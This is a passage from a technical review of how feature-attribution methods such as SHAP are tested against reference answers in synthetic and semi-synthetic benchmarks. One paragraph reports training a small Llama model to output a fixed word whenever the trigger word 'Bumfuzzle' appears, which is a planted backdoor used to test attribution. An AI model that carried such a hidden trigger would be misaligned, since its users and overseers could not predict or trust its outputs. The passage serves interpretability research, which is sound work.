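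All three methods handle the weighted sum well. On the other models, an error above zero need not mean that a method miscalculated, because the reference answers also depend on choices, such as the order in which features are added. Suppose a credit model multiplies salary by 1 for younger clients and by 3 for older ones, and an older client has a salary of 1. The output is 3. The benchmark's formula gives salary all 3 points and age none, because it adds age first, when salary is still zero. If age is added second, it contributes 2. The Shapley value averages both orders, giving 2 to salary and 1 to age. An exact Shapley calculation would therefore have a mean squared error of 1 on this case.

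The cancellation test has the same problem, but with the order reversed. Suppose a temperature reading adds 1 to a patient's risk unless the patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. For a patient who has taken the drug, the benchmark gives +1 to the reading and −1 to the drug, but the Shapley values are +0.5 and −0.5. Some of Shapley sampling's error on these two tests therefore comes from the benchmark's reference values rather than the method.

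KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling, the first two columns, estimate the same kind of value, so they should agree if they use the same baseline and enough samples. Yet on the two logical tests, KernelSHAP's error was about 35 times as large as Shapley sampling's for the handcrafted networks and four to five times as large for the trained ones. Lee and colleagues attribute such results to KernelSHAP's use of a linear model to approximate a nonlinear one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because its regression gives exact Shapley values for any model if it includes every set of features. A more likely cause is that it used too few sets. The logical tests have ten features and so 1,024 sets, and the cancellation test has 20 features and more than a million sets.

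The test in which a value of zero matters is also flawed. Lee and colleagues say that a good method should give a non-zero score to a heart rate of zero, which is clearly important to a prediction about a patient's heart. But their published formula measures a feature's importance by resetting it to zero, which changes nothing if it is already zero. The reference answer for the heart rate is therefore zero, so the perfect scores in that row do not show that the methods can recognise an informative zero.

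The most convincing of these tests uses a network in which some inputs add the same amount to the raw score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities. Any credit they receive for those probabilities is a mistake, regardless of how credit should be divided among the other inputs. Both Shapley methods correctly gave them none, but DeepLIFT, which passes differences in the output back through the network, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error to zero. On real data, researchers could easily have mistaken this bug for an ordinary disagreement between methods.

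### Whether handcrafted models resemble trained ones

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones. But they argue that building the model by hand is the only way to guarantee that it matches the data and behaves as intended. They add that the behaviours they test occur in practice, since features interact and cancel each other out in medicine and finance. They also supply trained networks for comparison.

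Those comparisons show that how a network is built can affect the result, even if its outputs are right. On the cancellation test, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 for the handcrafted network and 0.060 for the trained one. In the handcrafted network, the conflict pushes the gradients of the hidden units to zero, so a method that relies on gradients misses both features. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many units, so that some of the signal remains. Shapley sampling was clearly better than Integrated Gradients on the handcrafted network, but the two performed similarly on the trained one.

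KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling are less exposed to this problem because they use only the network's outputs. Two networks with the same output for every input have the same marginal Shapley values, whatever their weights. For these methods, the network's function should resemble one that a real model might learn. A function of ten features that either add up or interact in pairs is much simpler than a typical neural network, which Carmichael and Scheirer say has more interactions, involving more features, than the models in their own test. They conclude that a method that does badly on simple additive models should not be expected to do well on complicated ones. That seems reasonable when the method fails because there are too many features or interactions, but less so when it fails because of a peculiarity of the handcrafted network, like the vanishing gradients.

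Training a language model more heavily to respond to a known word can make its behaviour easier to attribute, but also much less like that of an ordinary language model. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama, an open language model, to reply with one fixed word whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". One version was trained mildly and the other more heavily. On a measure of how much of the attribution fell on the trigger word, Shapley sampling scored 0.06 for the mild version and 0.67 for the heavily trained one. But the heavily trained version answered only 8% of questions correctly on a test of school mathematics, compared with about 50% for the original model.

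### Removing one part of a bird

Another approach is to train a model in the usual way and experiment on it to obtain the reference answer. This removes the need to assume that the model learned a particular rule. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) did this in *FunnyBirds* with computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can redraw a picture without one of these parts, showing the background behind it.

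Hesse and colleagues include pictures of birds with missing parts in the training data, so that such pictures are not new to the classifier. If the remaining parts fit several species, the classifier learns to treat those species as equally likely.

For the reference answer, the researchers remove each part in turn and record how far the classifier's score for the species falls:

$$g_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } i)$$

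Hesse and colleagues then compare the order of these numbers with the order of the attributions, using the rank correlation ρ rescaled as (1 + ρ)/2, so that 1 means the same order and 0 the reverse. They did not test SHAP, but all the methods they tested were weak on this measure. They suggest that the methods may be unreliable about relative importance, or that a single score per region is too simple a description of the model.

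The weakness could also lie in the reference answer. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, and that the real model need not work this way. They defend the assumption by pointing out that most attribution methods also report one number per feature. But a Shapley value is also one number per feature, and it accounts for what happens when several features are missing at once.

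### When a single removal and the Shapley value disagree

In a simple example, a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so the single-removal reference is 0 for each, although removing both would lower the output to 0. If "unknown" means "removed", the value function is v(none) = 0 and v(1) = v(2) = v(both) = 1. Each feature contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its exact Shapley value is 1/2.

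The table compares this model with two others. Both features are present in every case.

| Model | Single-removal reference | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 for each feature present | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Outputs 1 if either feature is present | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Outputs 1 only if both features are present | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

A single removal measures what a feature adds when it comes last, while the Shapley value averages over every position. To find when the two agree, split the game into simpler ones, as in Shapley's proof. Let a_T be the value of the game that pays out only when every feature in the set T is present, and let |T| be the number of features in T. Then

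$$g_i = \sum_{T \ni i} a_T, \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{a_T}{|T|}$$

Both sums run over the sets that contain feature i. Removing the feature eliminates each joint term entirely, whereas the Shapley value gives the feature only an equal share of each term. In the model that needs only one of the two features, a₁ = a₂ = 1 and the joint term is −1, which keeps the output at 1 when both are present. The reference for each feature is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, while the Shapley value is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

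The test and the attribution method therefore agree for a feature if it has no joint terms or if its joint terms cancel out. They agree for every feature in an additive model. Agreement also requires both to use the same replacement for a missing feature. If the test sets the feature's value to zero and SHAP draws it from a dataset, they can disagree even about a weighted sum.

A difference in size alone would have little effect on a test that compares only rankings. With two features, the single-removal reference and the Shapley values always give the same ranking, because the joint term shifts both Shapley values by the same amount. A third feature can reverse the ranking. Suppose the model outputs 1 if either x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.1 if x₃ is present. With all three present, the single-removal reference is 0, 0 and 0.1, and the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The rank correlation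 is −1, so the exact Shapley values would get the lowest possible score on the FunnyBirds scale, 0.

The birds probably have this kind of redundancy. The parts can be combined in 2,592 ways, but only 50 of these combinations are species, so some of a bird's parts are often enough to identify it. If the tail and beak are enough, and so are the wings and feet, a classifier may remain confident when any one part is missing.

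The single-removal answer correctly shows what would happen if this bird lost only its tail, but it is the wrong standard for a method meant to divide the whole prediction among the parts. Five parts allow only 32 combinations of present and missing parts, so a researcher could use the FunnyBirds software to draw the bird in all 32 ways, run the classifier on each picture and calculate the exact Shapley values as a better standard.

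### From birds to outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues later extended the single-removal approach to three more kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 species that could be told apart without colour. They then turned each silhouette into a time series by tracing its outline and recording each point's distance from the centre. In both cases, they obtained the reference by removing parts from the original bird.

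The third kind of data was a table with three features, each taking one of 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The label depended on whether a weighted sum of sine curves exceeded 0.6. The researchers lowered one feature by a single step of 0.01, rather than removing it, and recorded the change in the model's output.

All the models were trained, and their F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) were 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for the table. The researchers argue that the lower scores don't invalidate the test, because the reference describes what each model does, whether or not its predictions are right.

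The comparison covered nine methods, including two versions of T-SHAP, which adapts Shapley values to time series by scoring stretches of time instead of single moments. The other seven were KernelSHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, plain gradients, RISE (which hides random parts of the input) and LORE (which learns simple rules around a case). Not every method was used on every kind of data. The table gives the results for the Shapley-based methods. Similarity is the overlap between the attribution and the reference, where 1 is perfect. Divergence is the distance between the two distributions, where 0 is perfect.

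| Data | Method | Similarity | Divergence | Highest similarity of any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 1.551 | 0.380 (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) |
| Time series | KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 5.315 | 0.522 (RISE) |
| Time series | T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.386 | 1.784 | 0.522 (RISE) |
| Time series | T-SHAP, windows | 0.424 | 1.055 | 0.522 (RISE) |
| Table | KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 2.315 | 0.980 (gradients) |

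The ranking of the six methods on the silhouettes depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity, at 0.293, but the best divergence. It also did best on a third measure, which scores how well a method distinguishes important pixels from random ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. LIME scored 0.932 and KernelSHAP 0.848, while the other four scored between 0.50 and 0.57. LIME and KernelSHAP had an advantage here because they first divided the image into regions that separated the bird from the background.

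KernelSHAP did very poorly on the time series by any measure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it failed because it treated every moment as an independent feature, and because they gave it only a small set of background examples to save time. A series could have up to 1,251 moments, so estimation error is another likely cause. T-SHAP, which treats stretches of time as features, did much better, and those stretches also correspond more closely to the bird parts in the reference. But both methods scored 0.49 on the third measure, which is no better than guessing.

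For the table, the choice of reference is a more likely cause of the result than estimation error. Estimation error should be fairly small, because three features have only eight possible sets and the researchers let KernelSHAP draw 25 samples. The reference was made by changing a feature by 0.01 and recording the effect, which is very nearly a calculation of the gradient, so it is unsurprising that gradients scored 0.98. Carmichael and Scheirer had already criticised Guidotti's earlier benchmark for using gradients as the reference.

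A weighted sum shows how far a correct method's answer can differ from the reference. Let the weights be 2 and 1 and the feature values 0.2 and 0.8. Lowering each feature by 0.01 changes the output by 0.02 and 0.01 respectively, so the reference gives the first feature two thirds of the importance. The researchers set KernelSHAP to replace missing features with zero, which makes the exact Shapley values 0.4 and 0.8 and gives the first feature only one third. The overlap between the two answers is 0.67, even though the model is additive and both calculations are correct.

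The other two methods that measure contributions from zero had similar scores on the table, 0.636 for DeepLIFT and 0.642 for Integrated Gradients, which fits the idea that measuring from zero lowers a method's score against the reference. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take their results as evidence of significant limitations in current methods, but for the table at least, much of the shortfall may come from the definition of importance. Calculating the exact Shapley values from all eight sets and scoring them against the same reference would help to settle this. If they also scored about 0.6, KernelSHAP would have done about as well as a correct Shapley method could.

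## Simulations that test whether attribution finds what matters in the data

Many people who use attribution want to learn about the outcome rather than the model. A grid operator, for example, wants to know what drives electricity demand. To test whether attribution can answer such questions, researchers compare a trained model's attributions with the rule that generated its data.

### Two errors in one score

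Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split the total error into model error, which lies in what the model learned, and estimation error, which comes from calculating its Shapley values. Model error can come from choosing the wrong kind of model or from training the right kind on too few rows. Estimation error arises after training, for instance when an algorithm uses only a sample of the cases or of the possible feature sets.

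A single score cannot separate the two. Suppose the outcome is 2x₁ + x₂, the features are independent with mean 0, and the case to explain is (1, 1). The Shapley values of the rule itself are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The table shows three possible results of the test.

| What the model learned | The model's exact Shapley values | What the algorithm reported | Total error per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
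| 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2x₁ + x₂ | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 0 |

The top row would not improve with a better algorithm, nor would the middle row with a better model. In the bottom row, the model has the weights the wrong way round and a programming error swaps the two columns, so two serious faults cancel out and the score is perfect. Checking the efficiency condition would not reveal these faults, because the reported values add up to the model's output of 3 in every row.

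To tell these situations apart, a researcher can also calculate the trained model's exact Shapley values. This is easiest when there are few players, as in *CAS*, where the three interventions form only eight sets. The reference values there are the exact Shapley values of the equation that generates the outcome. If a researcher evaluates the random forest on all eight sets, any remaining difference from the reference values must come from what the forest learned. In the earlier example, the correct values were 1.45, 0.425 and 0.175. If the forest learned everything correctly except the joint effect of the first two interventions, which it estimated as 0.45 instead of 0.9, its values would be 1.225, 0.2 and 0.175. The second intervention would lose more than half its credit even though the forest had learned its separate effect correctly.

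The results of *AGOP-IxG* are harder to diagnose. Its reference answer for the linear dataset is each feature's share of the rule, which matches the rule's own marginal Shapley values after removing the signs and rescaling, so it is a reasonable target for SHAP. But the network did not learn the rule perfectly, and 20 features form too many sets for SHAP to use them all by default. Both the network's error and SHAP's estimation error could therefore contribute to the gap between SHAP's values and the reference answer. Repeating the SHAP calculation with more sets until the values stopped changing would show how much of the gap was estimation error.

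### OpenXAI's guarantee

Another way to deal with model error is to design the data so that a good model has to follow the rule. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) claim to have done this in *OpenXAI*, a software framework for comparing attribution methods. They start from the problem that an accurate model may rely on correlated substitutes for the features in the rule, so an attribution that correctly named the substitutes would fail the test.

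Their generator, SynthGauss, removes such substitutes. By default, it creates ten well-separated clusters of rows with 20 features. Within a cluster, the features are independent and have variance 1. For each cluster, it chooses the relevant features at random, each with probability 1/4, and gives them random weights between −1 and 1. Only these features affect the labels in that cluster. The intended reference answer for a row is the set of features chosen for its cluster.

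Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate model possible on such data will follow this planted truth, but they make the much stronger claim that any accurate model will. Suppose a label is the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where the features are independent and normal with the same variance. A model that uses only x₁ + x₂ and one that uses only x₂ + x₃ are each right about 80% of the time. Because the features are independent, one can't substitute for another, but two imperfect models can still leave out different features and be equally accurate. On OpenXAI's synthetic data, the logistic regression was right 82% of the time and the neural network 90%. Nobody showed that either was the best possible model.

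The proof of the theorem also has a gap. It is a proof by contradiction that relies on the claim that if the most accurate model used the wrong features, a model with the right ones would be more accurate. That claim can be false, because a lookup table could memorize the label that goes with each row's value of some irrelevant feature. It would be 100% accurate on the dataset, and no model could be more accurate than that. A theorem about accuracy on new data would exclude the lookup table, but the proof refers to accuracy on the training data.

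Even an ideal model would need some features that are labeled irrelevant in the reference answer. Each cluster has its own rule, so the model must identify each row's cluster. The generator puts the center of each cluster 6 units along a different feature. For example, feature 1 is about 6 in one cluster and about 0 in the others. A model needs feature 1 to recognize that cluster, even if the generator didn't choose it as relevant there. If SHAP replaced the 6 with a value from another cluster, the model might apply the wrong rule and change its output. Feature 1 would then deserve some credit, but a comparison with the reference answer would count that credit as a mistake if feature 1 was labeled irrelevant. The features are independent within each cluster, but the different centers make them dependent across the whole dataset.

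The published scores do not test the guarantee. According to the appendix, the reference answers are the coefficients of the trained logistic regression. This model has one coefficient per feature for the whole dataset, so it cannot represent ten different rules. Plain gradients necessarily scored perfectly because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients. SHAP's rank correlation with the coefficients was 0.87 on the synthetic data and about 0 on a German credit dataset. SHAP values also depend on how far each feature is from its average, so these scores are weak evidence of how well SHAP works.

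In real data, too, good predictions reveal little about which features a model uses. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on gene activity data from cancer patients, using three different splits into training and test sets. All three classifiers labeled the test samples perfectly, but SHAP's top three genes differed substantially between them. This does not contradict OpenXAI's theorem, which assumes independent features, because the activity of different genes is usually correlated. But people who use attribution to find important genes are likely to have correlated data like these.

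### A suppressor experiment with small images

Attribution can also miss the reference answer even when the model is excellent and the calculation is accurate. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) examines this using artificial images in which some pixels are suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the class but useful for predicting it.

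Each image has 8 by 8 pixels and is the sum of three parts. The signal is a pattern with one blob in the upper left and another in the lower left, and it changes sign with the class. The distractor has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength varies at random regardless of class. The third part is correlated noise across the whole image. The upper right contains no information about the class, but a model can use it to estimate how much of the distractor to subtract from the upper left. The reference answer is the set of pixels in the signal pattern.

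Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and trained linear classifiers on 800 of the images in each dataset. The classifiers' accuracy rose from chance level with no signal to almost perfect with the strongest. The researchers then averaged the absolute attributions over each dataset's other 200 images to get one map.

The first score for each map was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant pixel gets a higher attribution than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second score used only the highest-ranked pixels. It penalizes irrelevant pixels with high attributions but not relevant pixels with low ones, because a classifier need not use every relevant pixel. The two scores ranked the methods similarly.

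LIME's median AUROC levelled off at about 0.6 even as the signal grew stronger. Two methods that shuffle one pixel at a time did no better. SHAP did moderately well, as did two methods that pass relevance back through a neural network. Methods based on covariance did best and were close to perfect at the strongest signal.

The simplest of these methods multiplies the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the pixels, which gives each pixel's covariance with the classifier's output. In the earlier example, where x₁ = y + x₂, the model x₁ − x₂ has weights of 1 and −1, which make the suppressor look as important as the useful feature. The method instead gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, their covariances with the output y. In data like these, a pixel is related to the class exactly when its covariance with the class is not zero. The method therefore calculates almost the same thing as the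 reference answer, so its near-perfect score is unsurprising. Wilming and colleagues say that covariance is enough for the best possible result on their metrics when the data are linear.

Much of the shortfall in SHAP's score probably comes from a difference between the reference answer and the exact Shapley values of a perfect model, which the two-part split leaves out. Model error was not the main cause, because the classifier was nearly perfect at the strongest signal and needed the upper right of the image to be that good. Exact calculation would not have removed the problem either. The researchers used a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations, and in the two-feature example both marginal and conditional Shapley values give credit to the suppressor.

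A harder version of the experiment, without the lower-left blob, supports this. Every signal pixel now overlapped with the distractor, so the classifier had to rely more on the upper right, and the attribution methods gave the suppressors even more credit. This was a failure by the test's standard, but any accurate description of this classifier would also have had to give the suppressors more credit. How much suppressors affect attributions in practice probably varies a lot between fields, and Wilming and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply elsewhere.

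### Four kinds of importance

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen avoid this mismatch by choosing the target first and then using an estimator designed for it. Their targets describe the population rather than any trained model. They define v(S) as the reduction in mean squared error from using the best possible prediction based on the features in S instead of the outcome's average. They use v(S) to define three numerical measures of importance, and add a fourth that indicates only whether a feature is needed.

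| Measure | What it means | Matched estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Structural importance | Whether the best possible prediction needs the feature | The top-ranked features from any of the estimators below |
| Stand-alone importance | How much the feature reduces the error when used alone | A model trained on that feature only |
| Unique importance | How much the error rises when the feature is removed and all others stay | LOCO, which retrains the model without the feature |
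| Shapley importance | The feature's average reduction in error over all orders | SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a trained model's accuracy |

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call stand-alone importance "marginal" and unique importance "conditional", but these terms do not refer to the marginal and conditional value functions. SAGE uses the conditional value function and keeps the trained model fixed instead of retraining it for each set of features.

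One of their examples shows how much the four measures can differ. Let Z and W be independent standard normal features, and let the outcome be Y = ZW + noise. A third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z that has no effect on Y. Suppose its correlation with Z is 0.9.

No feature predicts Y by itself. Given only Z, the best prediction of Y is still 0, because W is equally likely to be positive or negative. Z and Q together are no better. But Z and W together predict everything except the noise, so v(Z, W) = 1. With Q in place of Z, the best guess for Z is 0.9Q, so v(Q, W) = 0.9² = 0.81. With all three features, the value is still 1.

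Each feature's Shapley importance is its average contribution over the six orders in which the features can become known. Q contributes only in the order W, Q, Z, where it adds 0.81, so its average is 0.81/6 = 0.135. Z adds 1 in the order W, Z, Q and 0.19 in each of the two orders where it comes last, so its average is 1.38/6 = 0.23. W adds 1 in the three orders where Z is already known and 0.81 in the order Q, W, Z, so its average is 3.81/6 = 0.635.

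| | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural importance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stand-alone importance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique importance | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley importance | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

Without the proxy Q, Z and W would each have a Shapley importance of 0.5. Adding Q more than halves the importance of Z and raises that of W, though the rule has not changed. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen are right that Q's credit is not an error, because Q helps anyone who knows W but not Z. Someone who took the correct answer to be that Z and W matter equally and Q does not matter would conclude that SAGE had failed on all three features.

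Which measure to use depends on the decision. If a hospital already records W and Z, the relevant number is Q's unique importance of 0, so it should not pay to record Q as well. If it can record only one of the three, the stand-alone importances correctly show that none would help. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend Shapley importance for dividing credit among correlated measurements of the same underlying thing.

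### How well trained models recover Shapley importance

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen then tested how closely estimates from trained models came to these targets. They compared two tabular foundation models (TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2), three kinds of boosted trees, and an elastic net (a linear model). The features were normally distributed, the datasets had 200 or 1,000 rows, and the correlation within related pairs was 0, 0.5 or 0.9. They repeated each combination 50 times.

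SAGE was too slow to run with 50 features, so the Shapley results cover only ten features. Six of the ten were pure noise. Two others were a redundant pair that affected the outcome only through their average. The last two were a signal and its proxy. The exact importances came from formulas, so they have no simulation error.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of the features with non-zero importance that the estimates ranked at the top. The second is the rank correlation between the estimated and true importances, excluding the noise features.

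| Model | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Product of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.97 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.74 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.97 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.72 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.59 |
| LightGBM | 0.97 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.68 |
| CatBoost | 0.97 / 0.74 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 0.70 |
| Elastic net | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.49 / −0.04 | 0.36 / −0.01 |

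The study measured only total error, but the elastic net's results give some idea of what caused that error. When the outcome depended on a product, the elastic net did no better than always predicting the outcome's average. Its avoidable prediction error was 0.81 of the outcome's variance, compared with 0.80 for the average. SAGE did well with the other models on the same data, so the elastic net's poor recovery was due to model error.

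In the linear simulations, by contrast, the elastic net's avoidable error averaged only 0.014 of the variance, even with the 50-feature simulations included. Its rank correlation was still only 0.77. Because the model had learned the rule almost perfectly, most of the shortfall probably came from SAGE, which used only 128 cases, and from how the test scored rankings.

The scoring was strict because some of the true importances are equal or very close. At a correlation of 0.9, the formulas give 0.595 for the signal, 0.475 for each member of the redundant pair and 0.405 for the proxy, so small errors can change the order. Estimates are also unlikely to reproduce the exact tie within the redundant pair. If they separate the pair but otherwise order the four features correctly, the rank correlation is 0.95 rather than 1.

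Yasenov and Adams-Cohen conclude that the foundation models and boosted trees recover Shapley importance about equally well, which fits the table. They advise against reading much into small differences. They gave SAGE the true feature distribution, which no user would know for real data, so these results leave out the error from estimating it.

The foundation models had a clearer advantage on stand-alone importance, but the test's design may explain part of this. When the outcome depends on a product of features, every feature's stand-alone importance is 0. The absolute values of the boosted trees' estimates added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the outcome's variance, compared with 0.07 and 0.32 for the foundation models. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen had tuned the boosted trees on all the features, then used the same settings and number of trees to train on one feature at a time. They acknowledge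 that this encourages a model to fit noise. Separate tuning might have reduced the errors.

### SHAPformer and its rivals

A comparison of attribution methods is hard to interpret if each method explains a different model. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) introduced SHAPformer, a Transformer that forecasts a series of values and produces its own Shapley values. A Transformer is a neural network that learns how much weight to give each part of its input.

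SHAPformer does not need replacement values for unknown features because it was trained on incomplete inputs. The researchers hid each group of inputs at random half the time, so the network learned to make forecasts from any combination of groups. To explain a forecast, they ran the network on every combination, which meant 16,384 combinations for the 14 groups in their simulation.

The simulated data covered two weeks of hourly electricity demand. The network received the first week and had to predict the second. Demand depended on the hour, the day of the week, the month, holidays and a factor that scaled it up or down. Two other inputs were pure noise.

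The reference answer was a set of Shapley values for the program that generated the data. Hertel and colleagues calculated them with PermutationSHAP, which averages each input's contribution over random orderings of the inputs. When an input was unknown, they drew new values for it 1,000 times, ran the program and averaged the results. They did not draw new values for an input if the known inputs determined it. For example, the day of the week changes at midnight, so a series of weekdays reveals the hour. This rule makes the reference closer to conditional Shapley values than to marginal ones.

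| Method | Model it explained | Average error in overall importance (percentage points) | Average error for single forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | SHAPformer | 1.64 | 0.016 |
| WindowSHAP | Standard Transformer | 5.41 | 0.049 |
| PermutationSHAP | Standard Transformer | 7.98 | 0.056 |
| KernelSHAP | Standard Transformer | 11.09 | 0.063 |

SHAPformer came much closer to the reference than the alternatives did, but it differed from them in at least three ways. The models were different networks, and although their forecast errors were almost equal, at 0.060 and 0.059, they may have relied on different inputs. The value functions also differed, since PermutationSHAP ignored the dependencies that the reference included. Finally, PermutationSHAP was so slow that the researchers used only two random orders to compute its importances, so its error includes considerable sampling noise.

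SHAPformer also accepts complete inputs, so Hertel and colleagues could have applied PermutationSHAP to it. That would have shown whether most of the gap came from PermutationSHAP (if the error had stayed near 8 points) or from the standard Transformer (if it had fallen to about 2). They acknowledge that their reference assumes the model has learned the true process, and that a correct explanation of a model that learned something else would differ from the reference.

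SHAPformer's main error was underestimating the importance of the month. Sampling did not cause this, because SHAPformer evaluated every combination of inputs. Hertel and colleagues think the month's effect was too small compared with the noise in the data, which suggests model error, meaning that the network had not fully learned the effect.

They also argue that SHAPformer is true to both the model and the data, because training with hidden inputs teaches the network to use any of several correlated inputs. If two inputs are identical, the network must learn to forecast from either of them, and its Shapley values will tend to split the credit, as conditional Shapley values would. But when both inputs are present, the network may still use only one. The Shapley values would not reveal this, because they also depend on forecasts made with inputs missing, which a user who always supplies complete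 inputs will never see.

### One training run or a thousand

Some model error comes from chance. Training the same kind of model on a slightly different sample can change which features it uses, as happened with the cancer genes. Xiang and colleagues try to reduce this by training the model many times on random resamples of the data and combining the SHAP values. For each feature j, they add up the absolute SHAP values over the cases in each run and then calculate

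$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

Here P₀ⱼ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, mⱼ is the median of the non-zero totals and sⱼ is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature with a median of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and no zero totals scores 50. A feature with the same median, a standard deviation of 5 and zeros in a fifth of the runs scores 16. The score only ranks features. It is not a Shapley value, and the scores do not add up to a prediction.

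The test data had 600 rows in two classes and 1,000 features. Ten features had different averages in the two classes, with the largest difference for x₁ and the smallest for x₁₀. The other 990 had the same distribution in both classes. The model was XGBoost. The reference answer was the list of the ten features that differed, without a correct amount of credit for each.

| Method | Signal features in the top 12 | Rank of the lowest signal feature |
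|---|---|---|
| SHAP, one training run | 5 | 670 |
| RoSHAP, 10 runs | 8 | 317 |
| RoSHAP, 1,000 runs | 8 | 85 |

Xiang and colleagues write that the single run ranked four signal features in the top 12, but their results table shows five. The strongest signal, x₁, scored 0.00 and ranked 669th. A feature that no tree uses gets a SHAP value of zero, so the trained trees probably made little or no use of x₁. If so, SHAP described the model correctly, and the model had missed the feature.

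Averaging attributions over repeated training runs can reduce only the errors that vary from run to run. An elastic net cannot represent a product of two features, so averaging a thousand of its attributions would not recover the importances it missed in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's simulations.

The comparison with a single run may also exaggerate RoSHAP's advantage. In the 1,000 resampled runs, x₁ never had an importance of zero. It did in the single run, so that run must have been very unusual, unless the setup differed in some other way. Repeating the single-run test on many splits and reporting the average number of signal features found would give a fairer comparison.

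## Planting known signals in real data

Fully simulated data rarely resemble the data people want to explain. As a compromise, researchers can add a planted signal, a feature whose importance they control, to real photographs, brain scans or film reviews. They then train a model on the altered data, confirm that it relies on the signal and check whether an attribution method finds the signal.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe the kind of problem these tests imitate. A model learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and at a cancer centre, which prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. The model may learn to use the timestamp, because images with one show cancer far more often. A good attribution method should reveal this.

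Simply adding a timestamp to some images would be an unfair test, because the model might still rely on the tumours. An attribution method that correctly gave the timestamp no credit would then fail. Zhou and colleagues found this fault in an earlier test by Adebayo and colleagues, in which dogs always appeared against one kind of background and birds against another. The reference answer gave all the credit to the background, but a network trained on those pictures was accurate when shown the background alone, the animal alone or both.

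### Leaving the model no other clue

Zhou and colleagues prevent this by weakening the link between the original images and their labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and switch it otherwise, then plant the signal according to the new label. Without the signal, no model can have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. If r is 0.5, the new label is unrelated to the original image, so a model that ignored the signal would get 120 or more of 200 test images right about 0.3% of the time, and 190 or more practically never. High accuracy therefore shows, without any use of attribution, that the model relies on the signal.

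They tried this on photographs of easily confused bird species. They trained 100 networks, each on one pair of species with randomly reassigned labels. In the images with one of the two new labels, they blurred the edges, darkened the centre, shifted the colours in a stripe, added noise to a stripe or printed a watermark. They tested attribution on the networks that were more than 95% accurate, about 70% of the total.

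The reference answer was the whole region where the change could appear, in the images of both classes, because a missing watermark is also evidence. If only one class has watermarks, a network can identify the other by the absence of one, and attributing relevance to the empty region is then correct.

SHAP did best of the five methods. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution in the right region. The region covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have placed 40% there. With SHAP, the average pixel inside the region got roughly three times as much credit as one outside. Zhou and colleagues expected nearly 100% of the attribution to fall inside, because they believed that nothing outside the region could contribute to the network's high accuracy.

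That belief is wrong for some of the changes. Suppose the surroundings have a brightness of 0.4 or 0.7 with equal chance, the centre normally matches them, and darkening lowers the centre by 0.3. A centre of 0.4 could be normal in a dark photograph or darkened in a bright one. A network given only the centre can be right 75% of the time, while one also given the surroundings can always be right. The surroundings are therefore a suppressor variable, and some of the 31% of credit that SHAP placed outside the region may have been correct. The score also sums absolute values, so small errors on thousands of pixels accumulate even if they would otherwise cancel.

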